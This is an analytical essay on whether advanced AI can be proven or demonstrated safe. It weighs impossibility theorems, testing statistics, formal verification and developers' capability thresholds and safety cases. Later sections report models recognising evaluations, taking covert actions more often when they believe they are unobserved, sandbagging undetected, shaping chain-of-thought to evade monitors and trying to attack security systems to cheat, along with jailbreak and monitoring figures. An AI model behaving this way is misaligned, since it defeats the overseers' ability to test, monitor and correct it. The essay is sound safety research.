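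Yampolskiy's standard of safety is very strict. *Why They Disagree* (2025), which breaks his case into separate premises, includes his comparison of permanent control to a perpetual motion machine. On this view, guaranteeing safety would mean writing the most complex software ever and keeping it free of bugs for a century or more. In an interview (Lex Fridman Podcast, *Transcript for Roman Yampolskiy*), he says that more effort might bring 99.9% confidence but never 100%, and that a system making a billion decisions a second for a hundred years will eventually go wrong. Such a system would make about 3 × 10¹⁸ decisions, so even one error per trillion decisions would mean about three million errors.

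The arithmetic is correct, but disaster follows from it only if a single error can cause one. Banks' computers make errors every day, and checks catch most of them. An engineer who cannot eliminate errors can still try to ensure that no single one is fatal. Whether that would work against an error by a superintelligence is a fair question that can't be answered by counting decisions.

Yampolskiy accepts that programmers can verify simple AI, such as a program that plays noughts and crosses, as well as small, predictable programs in satellites or nuclear plants. His argument is about the hardest case, a superintelligence that keeps rewriting itself. Someone who cites him against a present-day chatbot or a medical scanner needs a further argument.

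### What would refute him

Yampolskiy ends with the challenge that the only way to definitively disprove his findings is to prove mathematically that AI safety is at least theoretically possible.

It is too much to demand that a critic of an impossibility proof prove the opposite. The critic only has to find a faulty step, which reopens the question. A mathematician who finds a mistake in a proof that an equation has no solution does not have to produce a solution.

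It is also unclear which proof he would accept. On the Lex Fridman Podcast, he likens accepting a mathematical proof to a democratic vote, and says that mathematicians have found errors in theorems trusted for centuries. Observation would not satisfy him either. In *On Controllability of AI*, he repeats his earlier rule that every security system eventually fails, and that if yours has not failed, you should wait longer. If people controlled a superintelligence for fifty years, that would be strong evidence against his thesis, but his rule would treat it only as a system that had not failed yet.

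The proof Yampolskiy asks for would also settle less than he suggests. Showing that a controllable superintelligence is possible would not show that any company had built one. And a company might build one without such a proof, as the Wright brothers flew without first proving that flight was possible. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who is very pessimistic about AI, makes a related point in a passage Yampolskiy reproduces, which is that a claim of impossibility covers every design anyone will ever think of, so a single working design would refute it.

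### Rice's theorem

Besides the missing proof, Yampolskiy cites theorems, the most important of which derive from Alan Turing's work of 1936. Suppose a checker could always determine correctly whether running a given computer program would harm people. Now consider a program that searches the even numbers from 4 upwards for one that is not the sum of two primes, and harms people if it finds one. Mathematicians have suspected since the eighteenth century that no such number exists, but nobody has proved it. The program is harmless exactly when they are right, so the checker would settle a famous open problem.

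Any other computation can replace the search for an even number. For any program T, we can write a new program that first runs T in isolation and then does harm if T finishes. The new program is harmful exactly when T finishes. A perfect checker for harm could therefore tell whether any given program will finish, and Turing proved that no procedure can do that. Manuel Alfonseca and colleagues used this construction to prove that no procedure can determine for every program whether it is harmful, and Yampolskiy reproduces their proof.

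Rice's theorem, published in 1953, generalises the result to any property that depends only on what a program computes and that some programs have and others lack. No procedure can decide correctly, for every program, whether it has such a property. In *Impossibility Results in AI*, a survey of such theorems, Brcic and Yampolskiy (2021) recommend Rice's theorem as a tool for finding limits on what anyone can deduce about AI.

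The theorem rules out only a checker that must give the right answer for every program. If the checker may sometimes answer "don't know", the contradiction disappears. Some programs are also easy to judge. If the programmer deletes the terrible instruction from the search for an even number, anyone can see that the program is harmless, although nobody knows whether the search will ever end.

A regulator can therefore require developers to write programs that come with proofs. In 1997 George Necula described "proof-carrying code", in which the supplier attaches a proof that a program obeys some rule, such as never touching another program's memory, and the recipient checks the proof with a short, simple program. In 2009 the makers of seL4, the core of an operating system, proved that its roughly 9,000 lines of code did what the specification required. The proof took about 20 person-years.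 It covers a small program and relies on stated assumptions about the hardware, but it was possible despite Rice's theorem.

*No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (2026) states a recent version of the limit in its title. A gatekeeper who admits only programs that pass a finite set of rules, and never admits a dangerous one, must reject some safe ones. This is a drawback if the rejected programs include the useful ones, but it does not mean that the gatekeeper must reject every safe program.

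Programs that rewrite themselves are harder to verify, since a proof about the current code may not cover later versions. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) argues that using one AI to supervise another doesn't solve the problem, because somebody must verify the supervisor too, and any finite chain of supervisors ends with an unverified one. If the supervisor is weaker than the system it watches, it will miss some harmful change. Löb's theorem also implies that a consistent formal system cannot, in general, prove its own soundness, so an AI may be unable to prove that a successor using the same reasoning is trustworthy.

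These are good reasons not to let an AI certify itself. But the final verifier can be a fixed proof checker, short enough for people to read, rather than another AI. No modification would run until its proof passed the checker. Yampolskiy objects that a system could store parts of its code outside itself, where the checker would not check them. That is a practical containment problem, and Rice's theorem does not show that it is unsolvable.

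### Unprovable or uncontrollable

But suppose the pessimists are right that nobody can ever prove an advanced AI safe, whether or not it is. If only a proof counts as a demonstration of safety, then s and f are both zero, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the lack of a proof is not evidence of either safety or danger. This creates a tension in Yampolskiy's argument, because the more strongly he shows that even a safe system couldn't be proven safe, the less he can infer danger from the lack of a proof.

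The same reasoning does not support optimism, because a likelihood ratio of 1 does not lower the probability of danger either. In *AI Risk Skepticism*, Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy (2023) therefore rightly criticise people who argue that we do not understand intelligence well enough to worry about AI.

Yampolskiy could give a better reply. Some impossibility results might show that nobody can control a superintelligence, as well as that nobody can prove it is controlled. Such a result would be direct evidence about the technology. Similarly, a proof that no brake can stop a train of a certain weight would be a reason to fear the train, regardless of whether it lacked a safety certificate. It therefore matters whether each theorem would rule out control itself or only proof of control.

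| Result | What it establishes | Does it make control unattainable? |
|---|---|---|
| Rice's theorem | No checker judges every program correctly | No, it limits proof |
| Löb's theorem | A consistent formal system cannot, in general, prove its own soundness | No, it limits proof |
| The "Disobey!" paradox | No AI can obey every conceivable order | Only if control means total obedience |
| Law of requisite variety | A controller can reduce the variety in a system's outputs only as far as its own complexity allows | Only if safety needs more variety than the controller has |
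| Limits on inferring preferences | Behaviour alone does not reveal what people want | Only for methods that use behaviour alone |
| Arrow's theorem | No rule for combining people's rankings meets a short list of reasonable conditions | No, it limits agreement on goals |

Yampolskiy's own proof, the "Disobey!" paradox, is meant to show that explicit control of AI is impossible. He distinguishes four kinds of control, using the example of a passenger who tells a self-driving car to stop. Under explicit control, the car stops at once, even in the middle of a motorway. Under implicit control, it pulls over where that is safe. Under aligned control, it guesses that the passenger needs a toilet and drives to the next rest stop. Under delegated control, it takes the passenger to the gym because exercise would do them good. The paradox arises when someone gives an AI under explicit control the order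 "Disobey!", because whether the AI obeys or disobeys, it also does the opposite.

This proves that perfect obedience to every order is impossible, but the failure is harmless. If a passenger somehow orders a lift to ignore the order, the lift can stay where it is. Brcic and Yampolskiy themselves mark the uncontrollability of AI as a result that lacks a fully rigorous proof and holds "under degenerate conditions". For delegated control, Yampolskiy argues instead that an AI with better values than ours would either impose them or replace us with people who shared them. This is a serious worry about one kind of design, but it is a forecast that he does not derive from a theorem.

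His proof that superintelligence is unpredictable has a similar gap. He argues that a person who could predict all its decisions would be equally intelligent, which contradicts the definition of superintelligence. But safety seldom requires predicting every decision. A beginner cannot predict a chess program's next move, but can be certain it will be legal if the software rejects illegal moves.

The results from control theory come closer to supporting Yampolskiy's claim. The cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby's law of requisite variety implies that a simple controller cannot steer a complex system precisely. A related theorem shows that the simplest of the best possible controllers must contain a model of the system it controls, and Yampolskiy infers that people cannot control what they cannot model. But Brcic and Yampolskiy point out that this theorem concerns optimal control, not sufficient control.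 A zookeeper can keep a lion off the street without a model of its mind, because a cage removes most of the lion's options. A superintelligence might find ways out that its keepers had not imagined. That is a reason for concern, but again it doesn't follow from the theorem.

The limits on inferring people's preferences from their behaviour are modest evidence of real difficulty. Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann proved that a person's behaviour is compatible with many combinations of goals and reasoning errors, and that preferring the simplest explanation does not remove the ambiguity. When someone loses at chess, for example, the moves alone do not show whether they played badly or meant to lose. An AI that learned human values only by watching people could therefore learn the wrong ones. This is a flaw in one approach, and Armstrong and Mindermann say that the remedy is to add assumptions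 about what people value.

Even a proof that nobody can control superintelligence would not prove that catastrophe would follow. Yampolskiy himself says that losing control need not mean an existential risk, and notes that babies do not control their parents but are much safer with them than alone. Anyone who concludes that superintelligence is deadly must also show that it would probably not care for us.

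### The assumptions of *The Alignment Trap*

Jasper Yao's *The Alignment Trap* (2025) is the most ambitious attempt to supply such proofs. Yao claims to give five independent proofs that safe, highly capable AI is unattainable. He assumes that advanced systems are flexible enough to produce almost any pattern of behaviour, that "safe" means safe on every possible input, that more errors never mean less risk, and that society tolerates fewer errors as systems become more powerful. His conclusion depends most on the second assumption, which rules out the levels of risk that people accept from every other technology.

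His argument about computational cost starts from a logical formula with m variables, each true or false. He imagines a system that acts safely when the formula is true and unsafely when it is false. The system is perfectly safe only if the formula is true in all 2ᵐ cases, and with 300 variables there are more cases than atoms in the observable universe. An unsafe case is easy to check once found, but no known method can quickly confirm, for every formula, that there are none. This problem is coNP-complete.

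Like Rice's theorem, this is a statement about the hardest cases. The formula "x or not x" can be seen to be true without checking every case, however many other variables there are. Designers may be able to choose systems whose safety is easy to check, though today's large neural networks are not among them.

Yao extends the result to imperfect safety, but his proof covers only error rates below 2⁻ᵐ, where m is the number of variables. He is wrong that, for any sufficiently complex system, this range includes one in a billion, the rate he says society would demand. With 100 variables, the proof applies only to error rates below about one in 10³⁰, which nobody demands. It reaches one in a billion only for systems with fewer than about 30 variables, and an ordinary computer can check all of their cases. Testing a larger system on about three billion random inputs is expensive but possible,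 and finding no errors would put the error rate below one in a billion with 95% confidence.

Two of Yao's proofs would be about control itself if they worked. In one, he concludes that safe systems take up no volume in the space of possible systems, so training will never find one. He argues that a tiny change to a safe system can always make it unsafe. This is true of a system at the very edge of the safe region. But he also assumes that the safety margin varies smoothly, which means that a system well inside the region stays safe under every sufficiently small change, so the region has volume. In his own experiment, 186 of 50,000 simple systems chosen at random (0.372%) had a chance of a hazard below his limit of 1%. He should have found none if such systems took up no volume.

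The other counts possible behaviours and finds that with m = 10 only one in about 10³⁰⁸ is safe. Yao defines m as the number of inputs on which a system can produce any pattern of yes and no. Ten inputs allow 2¹⁰, or 1,024, patterns, but he counts 2¹⁰²⁴. He also assumes that exactly one pattern is safe. Even if safe designs are very rare, as Yampolskiy also believes, developers do not pick designs at random. Engineers can likewise build bridges even though most arrangements of steel beams would collapse.

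Yao's claim about rare events is more convincing. A developer needs millions of cases to have a good chance of seeing a disaster that happens once in a million, and must let real disasters happen in order to learn from them. But people also learn from near misses, simulations and theory. Pilots practise engine fires in simulators, and engineers calculate a wing's strength before it flies.

He defends his focus on the worst case by arguing that an intelligent system with the wrong goals would search for the rare inputs on which its safeguards fail. This is his most important point, and random testing does not address it. But the argument assumes that the system has the wrong goals. It explains why an undetected flaw would be worse in a capable AI than in a calculator, without showing that the flaw exists.

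### Three million tasks without a failure

Developers can still test a system that nobody can prove safe. Two papers from 1993 established limits on what testing can show about software on which lives depend. In *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini showed that a program that has run for some time without failing has only about an even chance of running that long again, if you knew nothing about it beforehand. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Ricky Butler and George Finelli considered the standard for aircraft, which is less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours, or about 114,000 years.

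Butler and Finelli also rejected a popular shortcut for systems that run three versions of a program, written by separate teams, and take a vote. The shortcut multiplies the versions' small failure rates to get a tiny one, which is valid only if the versions fail independently. Experiments had shown that separate teams tend to make mistakes on the same difficult inputs.

Airliners have flown on such software for decades with very few disasters attributed to it. Aviation authorities never had a billion hours of test results beforehand, so they accepted evidence about how the makers had designed and checked the software. For a demonstration by testing, s was zero, so the lack of one was no sign that the aircraft were dangerous.

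AI developers can test to a less extreme standard more easily, because they can run many copies at once. Suppose a developer wants to show that a system causes a catastrophe in fewer than one in a million tasks. By the rule of three, this takes about three million tasks without a catastrophe. At one minute per task, a single copy would need nearly six years, but a thousand copies would finish in 50 hours. If one catastrophe occurred during the test, the developer would need about 4.7 million tasks in total to establish the same bound.

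Even a rate of one catastrophe per million tasks may be far too high, because a popular system might perform a billion tasks and cause about a thousand catastrophes. To keep the chance of even one below 5%, the rate per task must be below about one in 20 billion, and showing this would take nearly 60 billion tests. A developer can therefore rule out frequent catastrophes by testing alone, but not one that happens once in the system's lifetime.

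The calculation also requires the tests to be independent and to resemble real use. If the three million tasks are slight variations on 1,000 originals, and the system handles all variations of an original the same way, the developer has in effect run 1,000 tests, and the upper bound rises to 0.3%. Testers must also be able to recognise a developing catastrophe and stop it before it does real damage.

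### Systems that recognise a test

A sleeping pill does not behave differently in a clinical trial because it is a trial. An AI system might. Let q be the chance of a catastrophe in a real task, and suppose that the system recognises a share r of its tests and always behaves well on those. Each test then produces a catastrophe with probability q × (1 − r), so three million clean tests show only that

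q < 0.000001 / (1 − r)

If the system recognises nine in ten tests, the bound weakens from one in a million to one in 100,000. If it recognises 999 in 1,000, the bound is one in 1,000, and if it recognises all of them, there is no bound. Testers rarely know what share of the tests the system recognises, so they cannot correct for it.

There is good evidence that r is no longer near zero. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025) gave AI models 1,000 transcripts, some from tests and some from real use. If given one of each, the best model would rate the test as more test-like about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people and 50% for guessing. The models were asked to judge the transcripts, so this does not show that they do so unprompted.

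In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) trained OpenAI models not to take covert actions, such as secretly withholding information. In one model, the rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4%. But the models often remarked in their written reasoning that they were probably being tested. When the researchers altered that reasoning, models took fewer covert actions if they believed they were being tested and more if they did not. Part of the improvement may therefore have come from the models recognising the test.

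By February 2026 the problem had begun to limit what outside testers could conclude. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6 reports that Apollo Research, a testing organisation, saw no flagrant misbehaviour in preliminary tests. But the model often mentioned that it might be in a test, so Apollo did not expect to learn much about its alignment without substantial further experiments.

The ability to recognise a test raises f, because it gives a dangerous system a better chance of passing. A clean record is therefore less reassuring than it would have been for an older model. Recognising a test is not itself dangerous, since an honest employee can also tell when an inspector is present. But the higher rate of covert action among models that believed nobody was testing them is direct evidence of bad behaviour, although of a much milder kind than a catastrophe.

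### Guaranteed safe AI

Some researchers accept that testing cannot give enough assurance and conclude that developers should build AI that comes with proofs of safety. In *Provably Safe Systems*, Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro (2023) call this the only path to controllable superhuman AI. They argue that finding a proof may take enormous intelligence, but a short program can check it line by line. People could therefore let a powerful, untrusted AI write software and a proof that the software is safe, and run the software only if the proof passes. Even a superhuman AI cannot produce a valid proof of a false statement from true premises.

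*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) turned this into a general framework with three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect its surroundings. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces a checkable proof that the AI meets the specification if the world model is right. The guarantee may be a limit on the probability of harm, so the framework does not need the 100% certainty that Yampolskiy demands.

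For example, if an AI managed an electricity grid, the world model would contain the power stations, the lines and the range of possible demand. The specification might require the frequency to stay within certain limits, and the proof would show that no decision open to the AI can push it outside them. But if the world model leaves out that transformers overheat in a heatwave, the grid can still fail even if the proof is flawless. Such a demonstration has a low f only if the world model is good, which engineers have to establish by observation.

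For a general-purpose AI, the world model would have to include people. The framework ranks safety specifications from level 0 (no specification) to level 7, which would capture everything people might want in every context. On the Lex Fridman Podcast, Yampolskiy praised the paper and said he had proposed formal proofs himself in 2011, before deciding they would never reach 100%. He asked how anyone could prove anything about people's inner states when he could not tell whether his interviewer was happy or sad. Developers would also have to verify the hardware, the channel through which people give instructions, and the verifier itself.

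Andrew Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) makes the same objection using the example of a machine that makes DNA. Its designers might prove that it will never make any sequence on a list of known dangerous sequences. To prove that it will never make anything harmful, they would need a model that predicts what an arbitrary sequence does in a human body, and biologists have nothing close to such a model. The objection is strong against guarantees about the whole world but much weaker against the limited guarantee about the list, which would still be useful.

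In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues used Reluplex, a verification program, to prove safety properties of neural networks designed to prevent aircraft collisions. Each network had 300 artificial neurons and only five inputs, while a large language model has billions of adjustable numbers and accepts any text. Progress has been faster in getting AI to write ordinary software with proofs. *A Benchmark for Vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language models could write programs that provably met formal specifications. The models succeeded on 82% of the tasks in one programming language designed for verification and 27% in another. These were mostly small programs with exact specifications. Nobody has published a comparable proof for a general-purpose AI system.

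If such tools become easy to use, the lack of a proof will become evidence of danger for the products they suit. Suppose that in ten years 80% of sound grid controllers have an accepted proof, and so do 5% of dangerous ones, because the world models their proofs rely on have gaps. Learning that a controller has no proof would then multiply the odds that it is dangerous by nearly five. For a general-purpose assistant that nobody knows how to specify, s would still be close to zero, so the lack of a proof would be as weak a sign of danger as it is now.

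## AI developers who cannot rule a danger out

Nobody knows how to prove that a general-purpose AI system is safe, but developers still have to decide whether to release each new one. The leading developers therefore set capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability at which they have promised stronger safeguards, and test whether a new model has reached one. If the tests are inconclusive, they act as if it has. This policy resembles the not-proven-safe argument, and some journalists have reported its use as a finding of danger.

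### A rule for doubtful cases

By May 2025, Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, had such a rule in its Responsible Scaling Policy. Anthropic said the policy required stronger protections for a model that reached a threshold, and also for a model that it had "not yet determined" to be sufficiently far below one. The relevant threshold was the ability to give significant help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons to people with only a basic scientific education. The stronger protections, called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), include programs that block a narrow range of weapons-related answers, and more than 100 security controls against theft of the model.

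OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, has a similar policy with two levels. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines a "High" capability as one that could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and a "Critical" capability as one that could open unprecedented new routes. OpenAI must have sufficient safeguards before it releases a High model, and for a Critical model it also needs them during development. The framework prioritizes risks that meet five criteria, one of which is plausibility. The European court set a similar minimum in the *Pfizer* case when it excluded purely hypothetical risks.

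As a rule of conduct this is easy to defend, because the company has a third choice besides releasing the model unprotected and not releasing it at all. Let C be the cost of the safeguards, L the loss if the model is dangerous and unprotected, and e the share of that loss the safeguards would prevent. If p is the probability of danger, the safeguards are worth having when

p > C / (e × L)

Safeguards that would prevent half of a loss 1,000 times their cost are worth having if the probability of that loss is above 0.2%. Anthropic expected its safeguards to need only moderately more computing power and to block some legitimate requests. A company can therefore apply such safeguards to a model it thinks is almost certainly harmless.

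### What the companies wrote

The companies' announcements include all three conclusions that people usually draw when something hasn't been shown to be safe: that it is dangerous, that its safety is unknown, and that people should treat it as dangerous for now.

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. Because the model had clearly outperformed its predecessor on tests related to weapons, Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) concludes that "we could not rule out the need for the ASL-3 Standard". This describes what the company knew, and in the same sentence Anthropic calls its decision to apply the safeguards "a precautionary measure". It had also planned to apply them early, to have them ready before a model needed them and to start improving them. Those reasons hold even for a model that is probably below the threshold.

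In July 2025 OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, which carries out tasks on a computer by itself. In the system card, the document that describes a model's tests and safeguards, OpenAI wrote that "we have decided to treat this launch as High capability" in biology and chemistry. OpenAI was stating a decision without claiming to believe that the model had reached that level. It said it had no "definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm.

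OpenAI used nearly the same words about hacking in February 2026, when it released the programming model GPT-5.3-Codex. It said it was "treating" the launch as High in cybersecurity, again without definitive evidence, because "we cannot rule out the possibility" that the model could reach the threshold.

The wording changed with Astra, a more capable model later released as GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), dated 7 August, said that "we cannot rule out Critical capability level at this time". On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) said, "We now believe Astra meets the Critical cybersecurity capability threshold". Of all these statements, only the last expresses a belief that the model has the dangerous ability.

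People who repeated the announcements often lost the distinction between a possible danger and an established one. Fortune (2026) quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, calling GPT-5.3-Codex "our first model that hits 'high' for cybersecurity", although his company had said only that it might. The headline of Semafor's *OpenAI warns its latest model raises bioterror risk* (2025) presented the decision on ChatGPT agent as a finding, while the article itself said the model "might" raise the risk. An OpenAI researcher quoted by Fortune (2025) was more careful. He could not say for sure that the model would enable a novice to cause severe harm, but thought it would have been "deeply irresponsible" to release it without safeguards. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit security organisation, also described the rating accurately in *Risky Business*, which praised OpenAI for choosing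 "High" without definitive evidence of risk.

### What an outsider can infer

How much we can infer about a model from "cannot rule out" depends on how readily the developer clears models that really are below the threshold. Both companies had cleared some. Anthropic had found Claude 3.7 Sonnet far enough below its weapons threshold, and Claude Sonnet 4, which it evaluated alongside Opus 4, was not close to it either. OpenAI had judged both GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and GPT-5.2-Codex, the model before GPT-5.3-Codex, very capable in cybersecurity but below High. So s was well above zero for these narrow questions.

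It was not the same for every safe model, however. Anthropic explains that the nearer a model comes to a threshold, the longer it takes to determine its status. A developer can quickly clear a model that fails even the easy tests, but may need months to clear one that is just short of the threshold. Suppose, for illustration, that developers test 200 models before release:

| Where the model really stands | Models | Cleared in time | Not cleared |
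|---|---|---|---|
| Far below the threshold | 120 | 114 | 6 |
| Just below it | 60 | 12 | 48 |
| At or above it | 20 | 1 | 19 |

Of the 73 models that the developers cannot clear, 19 have the dangerous ability, so the probability that a model has it rises from 10% to 26% when its developer cannot clear it. Of the same 73 models, 67 (92%) are either over the threshold or just below it, compared with 40% of all the models tested. A developer's inability to rule out the danger is therefore strong evidence that a model is at least near the threshold, but much weaker evidence that it has crossed it.

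Anthropic also had direct evidence about Opus 4. The model did better than its predecessor on tests of acquiring viruses, and some outside testers reported that its performance was qualitatively different from that of any model they had tested before. Like the nerve damage from thalidomide, these results would be reasons for concern even if nobody had asked for a demonstration of safety.

Readers learn little from an announcement that a developer makes about every model. OpenAI repeated the sentence about ChatGPT agent almost word for word for the reasoning version of GPT-5, and by February 2026 it was treating GPT-5.3-Codex as High in biology "like other recent models". That may be the right policy, but someone who hears that the next model is also rated High in biology learns almost nothing new about it, because OpenAI would very probably have said so whether or not the model was dangerous.

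### How the four suspicions turned out

By early December 2026 the developer had confirmed one of the four suspicions, and the other three were still open.

| Model and suspicion | What followed | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4, weapons (May 2025) | Anthropic said it would keep testing and might remove the safeguards. It does not appear to have published a final verdict | Open |
| ChatGPT agent, biology (July 2025) | OpenAI treated GPT-5 and later models the same way | Open |
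| GPT-5.3-Codex, hacking (February 2026) | OpenAI assessed a later model, GPT-5.6 Sol, at High | Open for GPT-5.3-Codex itself |
| GPT-6 Astra, hacking (August 2026) | OpenAI declared the Critical threshold reached 25 days later | Confirmed by OpenAI |

The share of suspicions that were correct could therefore be anything from 25% to 100%. No developer has refuted one, but this is weak evidence that they were all correct, because confirming a suspicion is much easier than refuting it. Testers can confirm that a model can break into well-protected computers by watching it do so, but to refute this they would have to show that no user could get it to, with any tools or instructions. Once the safeguards are running, the company also has little reason to spend months trying to refute the suspicion, and by then it will usually have a newer model to test.

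The evidence on Astra is strong. It scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known security flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that the model might have seen those flaws in training, so it built another test from 20 serious flaws that became known more recently. During that test, Astra found and used two previously unknown flaws. In sessions led by experts, it found more unknown flaws in a protected browser and a protected operating system and built working attacks from them, which lucky guessing cannot explain. However, the threshold mentions "many" protected systems, and OpenAI's published examples come from only a few, so outsiders have to trust the company's judgment on that point.

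Confirming that a model has a dangerous ability does not show that releasing it will cause harm, because the harm also depends on the model's safeguards. OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, two days after calling it Critical, because it believed that its safeguards had sufficiently reduced the risk of severe harm.

### A trial with 153 novices

The suspicion about biology remains unresolved partly because it is hard to test properly. Most tests measure what a model knows, while the threshold concerns what a beginner could do in a laboratory with its help. In a randomised trial published in February 2026, Hong and colleagues gave 153 people with little laboratory experience a series of tasks resembling steps in producing a virus. Some could use AI models from mid-2025 as well as the internet, and the others had only the internet. In the AI group, 5.2% completed the core sequence of tasks,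 compared with 6.6% in the other group.

Those percentages represent four people out of 77 and five out of 76. The AI group's success rate was 0.79 times the other group's, and the usual formula gives a 95% confidence interval of about 0.22 to 2.8. The result is compatible with AI cutting the success rate by three quarters or nearly tripling it. If AI doubled the rate, a trial of this size would have a little more than a one in four chance of detecting it. The researchers would have needed about 640 people for an 80% chance.

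The trial is still evidence, because by a rough calculation its main result is two to three times as likely if AI makes no difference as if AI doubles the success rate. The other results slightly favoured a benefit from AI. The AI group did better on four of the five tasks, and when the researchers pooled all the tasks, they estimated that AI multiplied success by 1.4, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. Readers who expected AI to turn novices into virologists should be less worried, but the trial gives no reason to stop suspecting a modest benefit.

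The models have also changed since then. A trial takes months to run and publish, and by then the companies have replaced the models it tested. OpenAI therefore could not have settled its biology rating for a 2026 model by citing Hong and colleagues, whatever they had found.

### Arguments that a model is safe enough

Engineers who build aircraft and nuclear plants often have to write a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. Some researchers want AI developers to do the same. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposes that developers should be able to explain why their systems are safe enough to develop or release, meaning that they pose no unacceptable risk. A safety case is thus an attempt to demonstrate safety without the certainty that Yampolskiy asks for.

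In 2024, Joshua Clymer and colleagues sorted the arguments a developer could make for an AI system's safety into four kinds. The developer can argue that the system is unable to cause a catastrophe. If the system is able to, the developer can argue that control measures would stop it, or that it is trustworthy and would not do harm even if given the opportunity. For systems too advanced for people to judge, the developer might rely on the advice of other AI systems that have proved trustworthy.

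Inability is the simplest of these arguments, and developers implicitly make it whenever they clear a model. To show that a model cannot give a novice significant help with a biological weapon, a company needs something like the five premises below. The figures are invented, and each is the probability that a premise holds if those above it do.

| Premise | How it could fail | Probability |
|---|---|---|
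| The company has considered every realistic way to do the harm | Someone finds another way | 95% |
| A model that fails the tests could not help with the real thing | The tests are harder than the real task or measure the wrong skill | 90% |
| The testers brought out everything the model can do | Users find better tools or instructions | 90% |
| The model did not deliberately underperform | The model recognises the test and hides its ability | 98% |
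| Nothing after release will add to the model's abilities | Somebody retrains it or connects it to new equipment | 95% |

The probability that all five premises hold is 0.95 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.98 × 0.95, or about 72%. Although each premise looks solid, there is a 28% chance that at least one is false and the argument fails. The probability that the model is dangerous is at most 28% and could be much lower, because the conclusion can be true even if the argument for it fails. If one in ten models whose argument fails were over the threshold, the probability of danger would be about 2.8%.

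Developers have already had trouble with some of these premises. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that OpenAI built for long tasks. When employees began using it, it failed in ways that pre-deployment tests had not covered, and OpenAI paused access. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with GPT-6 Astra, reports that when researchers pushed the model to evade monitoring, it could underperform on tests without being detected. Because OpenAI had mostly instructed it to do so, this shows that the model can hide its abilities, not that it does so of its own accord.

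### From inability to control and trust

The developer of a model that has reached the Critical level cannot make an inability argument, so OpenAI had to argue for Astra's release on other grounds. Its evidence of control included tests with jailbreaks, which are instructions that trick a model into ignoring its restrictions. Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden hacking requests that used jailbreaks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Separate programs then check the requests and answers. If they caught 95% of what got past the model, only about 0.4% of the requests would succeed. But, as with aircraft software that takes a vote, multiplying the failure rates is valid only if the layers fail independently, and a jailbreak that works on the model may also work on a program that checks it.

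To test whether its models were trustworthy, OpenAI gave them the hardest tasks from a hacking test and left a way to cheat by attacking the surrounding security systems. Without the usual safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol tried this in 56% of the tests that imitated the original conditions, and Astra never did. By the rule of three, even 100 independent tests without an attempt would still be consistent with a rate of up to 3%, and that limit holds only if Astra did not realise it was being tested.

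Companies monitor models partly by reading their chain of thought, the written reasoning a model produces before it answers. OpenAI also acknowledged that Astra was less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to include incriminating information there, and better able to control what it wrote. That weakens the argument from control and makes the argument from trustworthiness harder to check.

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any reinforcement learning run on a leading model. (Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding it for success at tasks.) Ideally the documentation would amount to a full safety case, but OpenAI calls this an "aspirational north star". It doubts that a safety case for AI can yet be as rigorous as one for aviation or nuclear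 power, because each new level of capability brings unexpected complexity.

The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* lists fairly concrete guidelines, including records of the agents' activity that nobody can alter, limits on how often a model may recognise that it is being tested before its training must stop, and monitors that can pause a run before it does harm. IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* adds that several senior managers should review each safety case, and that each of them should be able to veto the run. Their performance reviews should cover the safety case and the response to any incident. The veto guards against one careless manager, but all these managers work for the company that wants the model.

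The blogger thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, thought the guidelines would be a great improvement if OpenAI carried them out in full, but would still not amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced intelligence. He wanted an attempt at misbehaviour to count as an incident even if the safeguards stopped it. The Indian Express points out that the guidelines apply only to training, not to a model's use inside the company or by the public. The safety engineers Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) have more basic doubts, and in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* they call for rethinking the foundations of safety cases for advanced AI.

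By 18 November, OpenAI had reported introducing safety cases. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says that the company relies mainly on isolation and monitoring during training, when it knows least about a model's behaviour, and more on the model's own good behaviour after release. Each stage needs a safety review before the next can begin.

Two days earlier it had signed agreements with four outside organisations, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, whose assessments are meant to complement the safety cases. Apollo's task shows what an argument from trustworthiness requires. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Apollo will assess four claims: that training did not reward models for subverting their developers, that models do not attempt this under demanding tests, that they have not attempted it inside the company, and that monitors could detect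 the reasoning behind it. The claim about past attempts depends on the claim about detection, since a clean record is weak evidence if the monitors would have missed an attempt. Thezvi considers the organisations good choices but complains that they have less than the employee-level access Altman had promised.

### Models that failed

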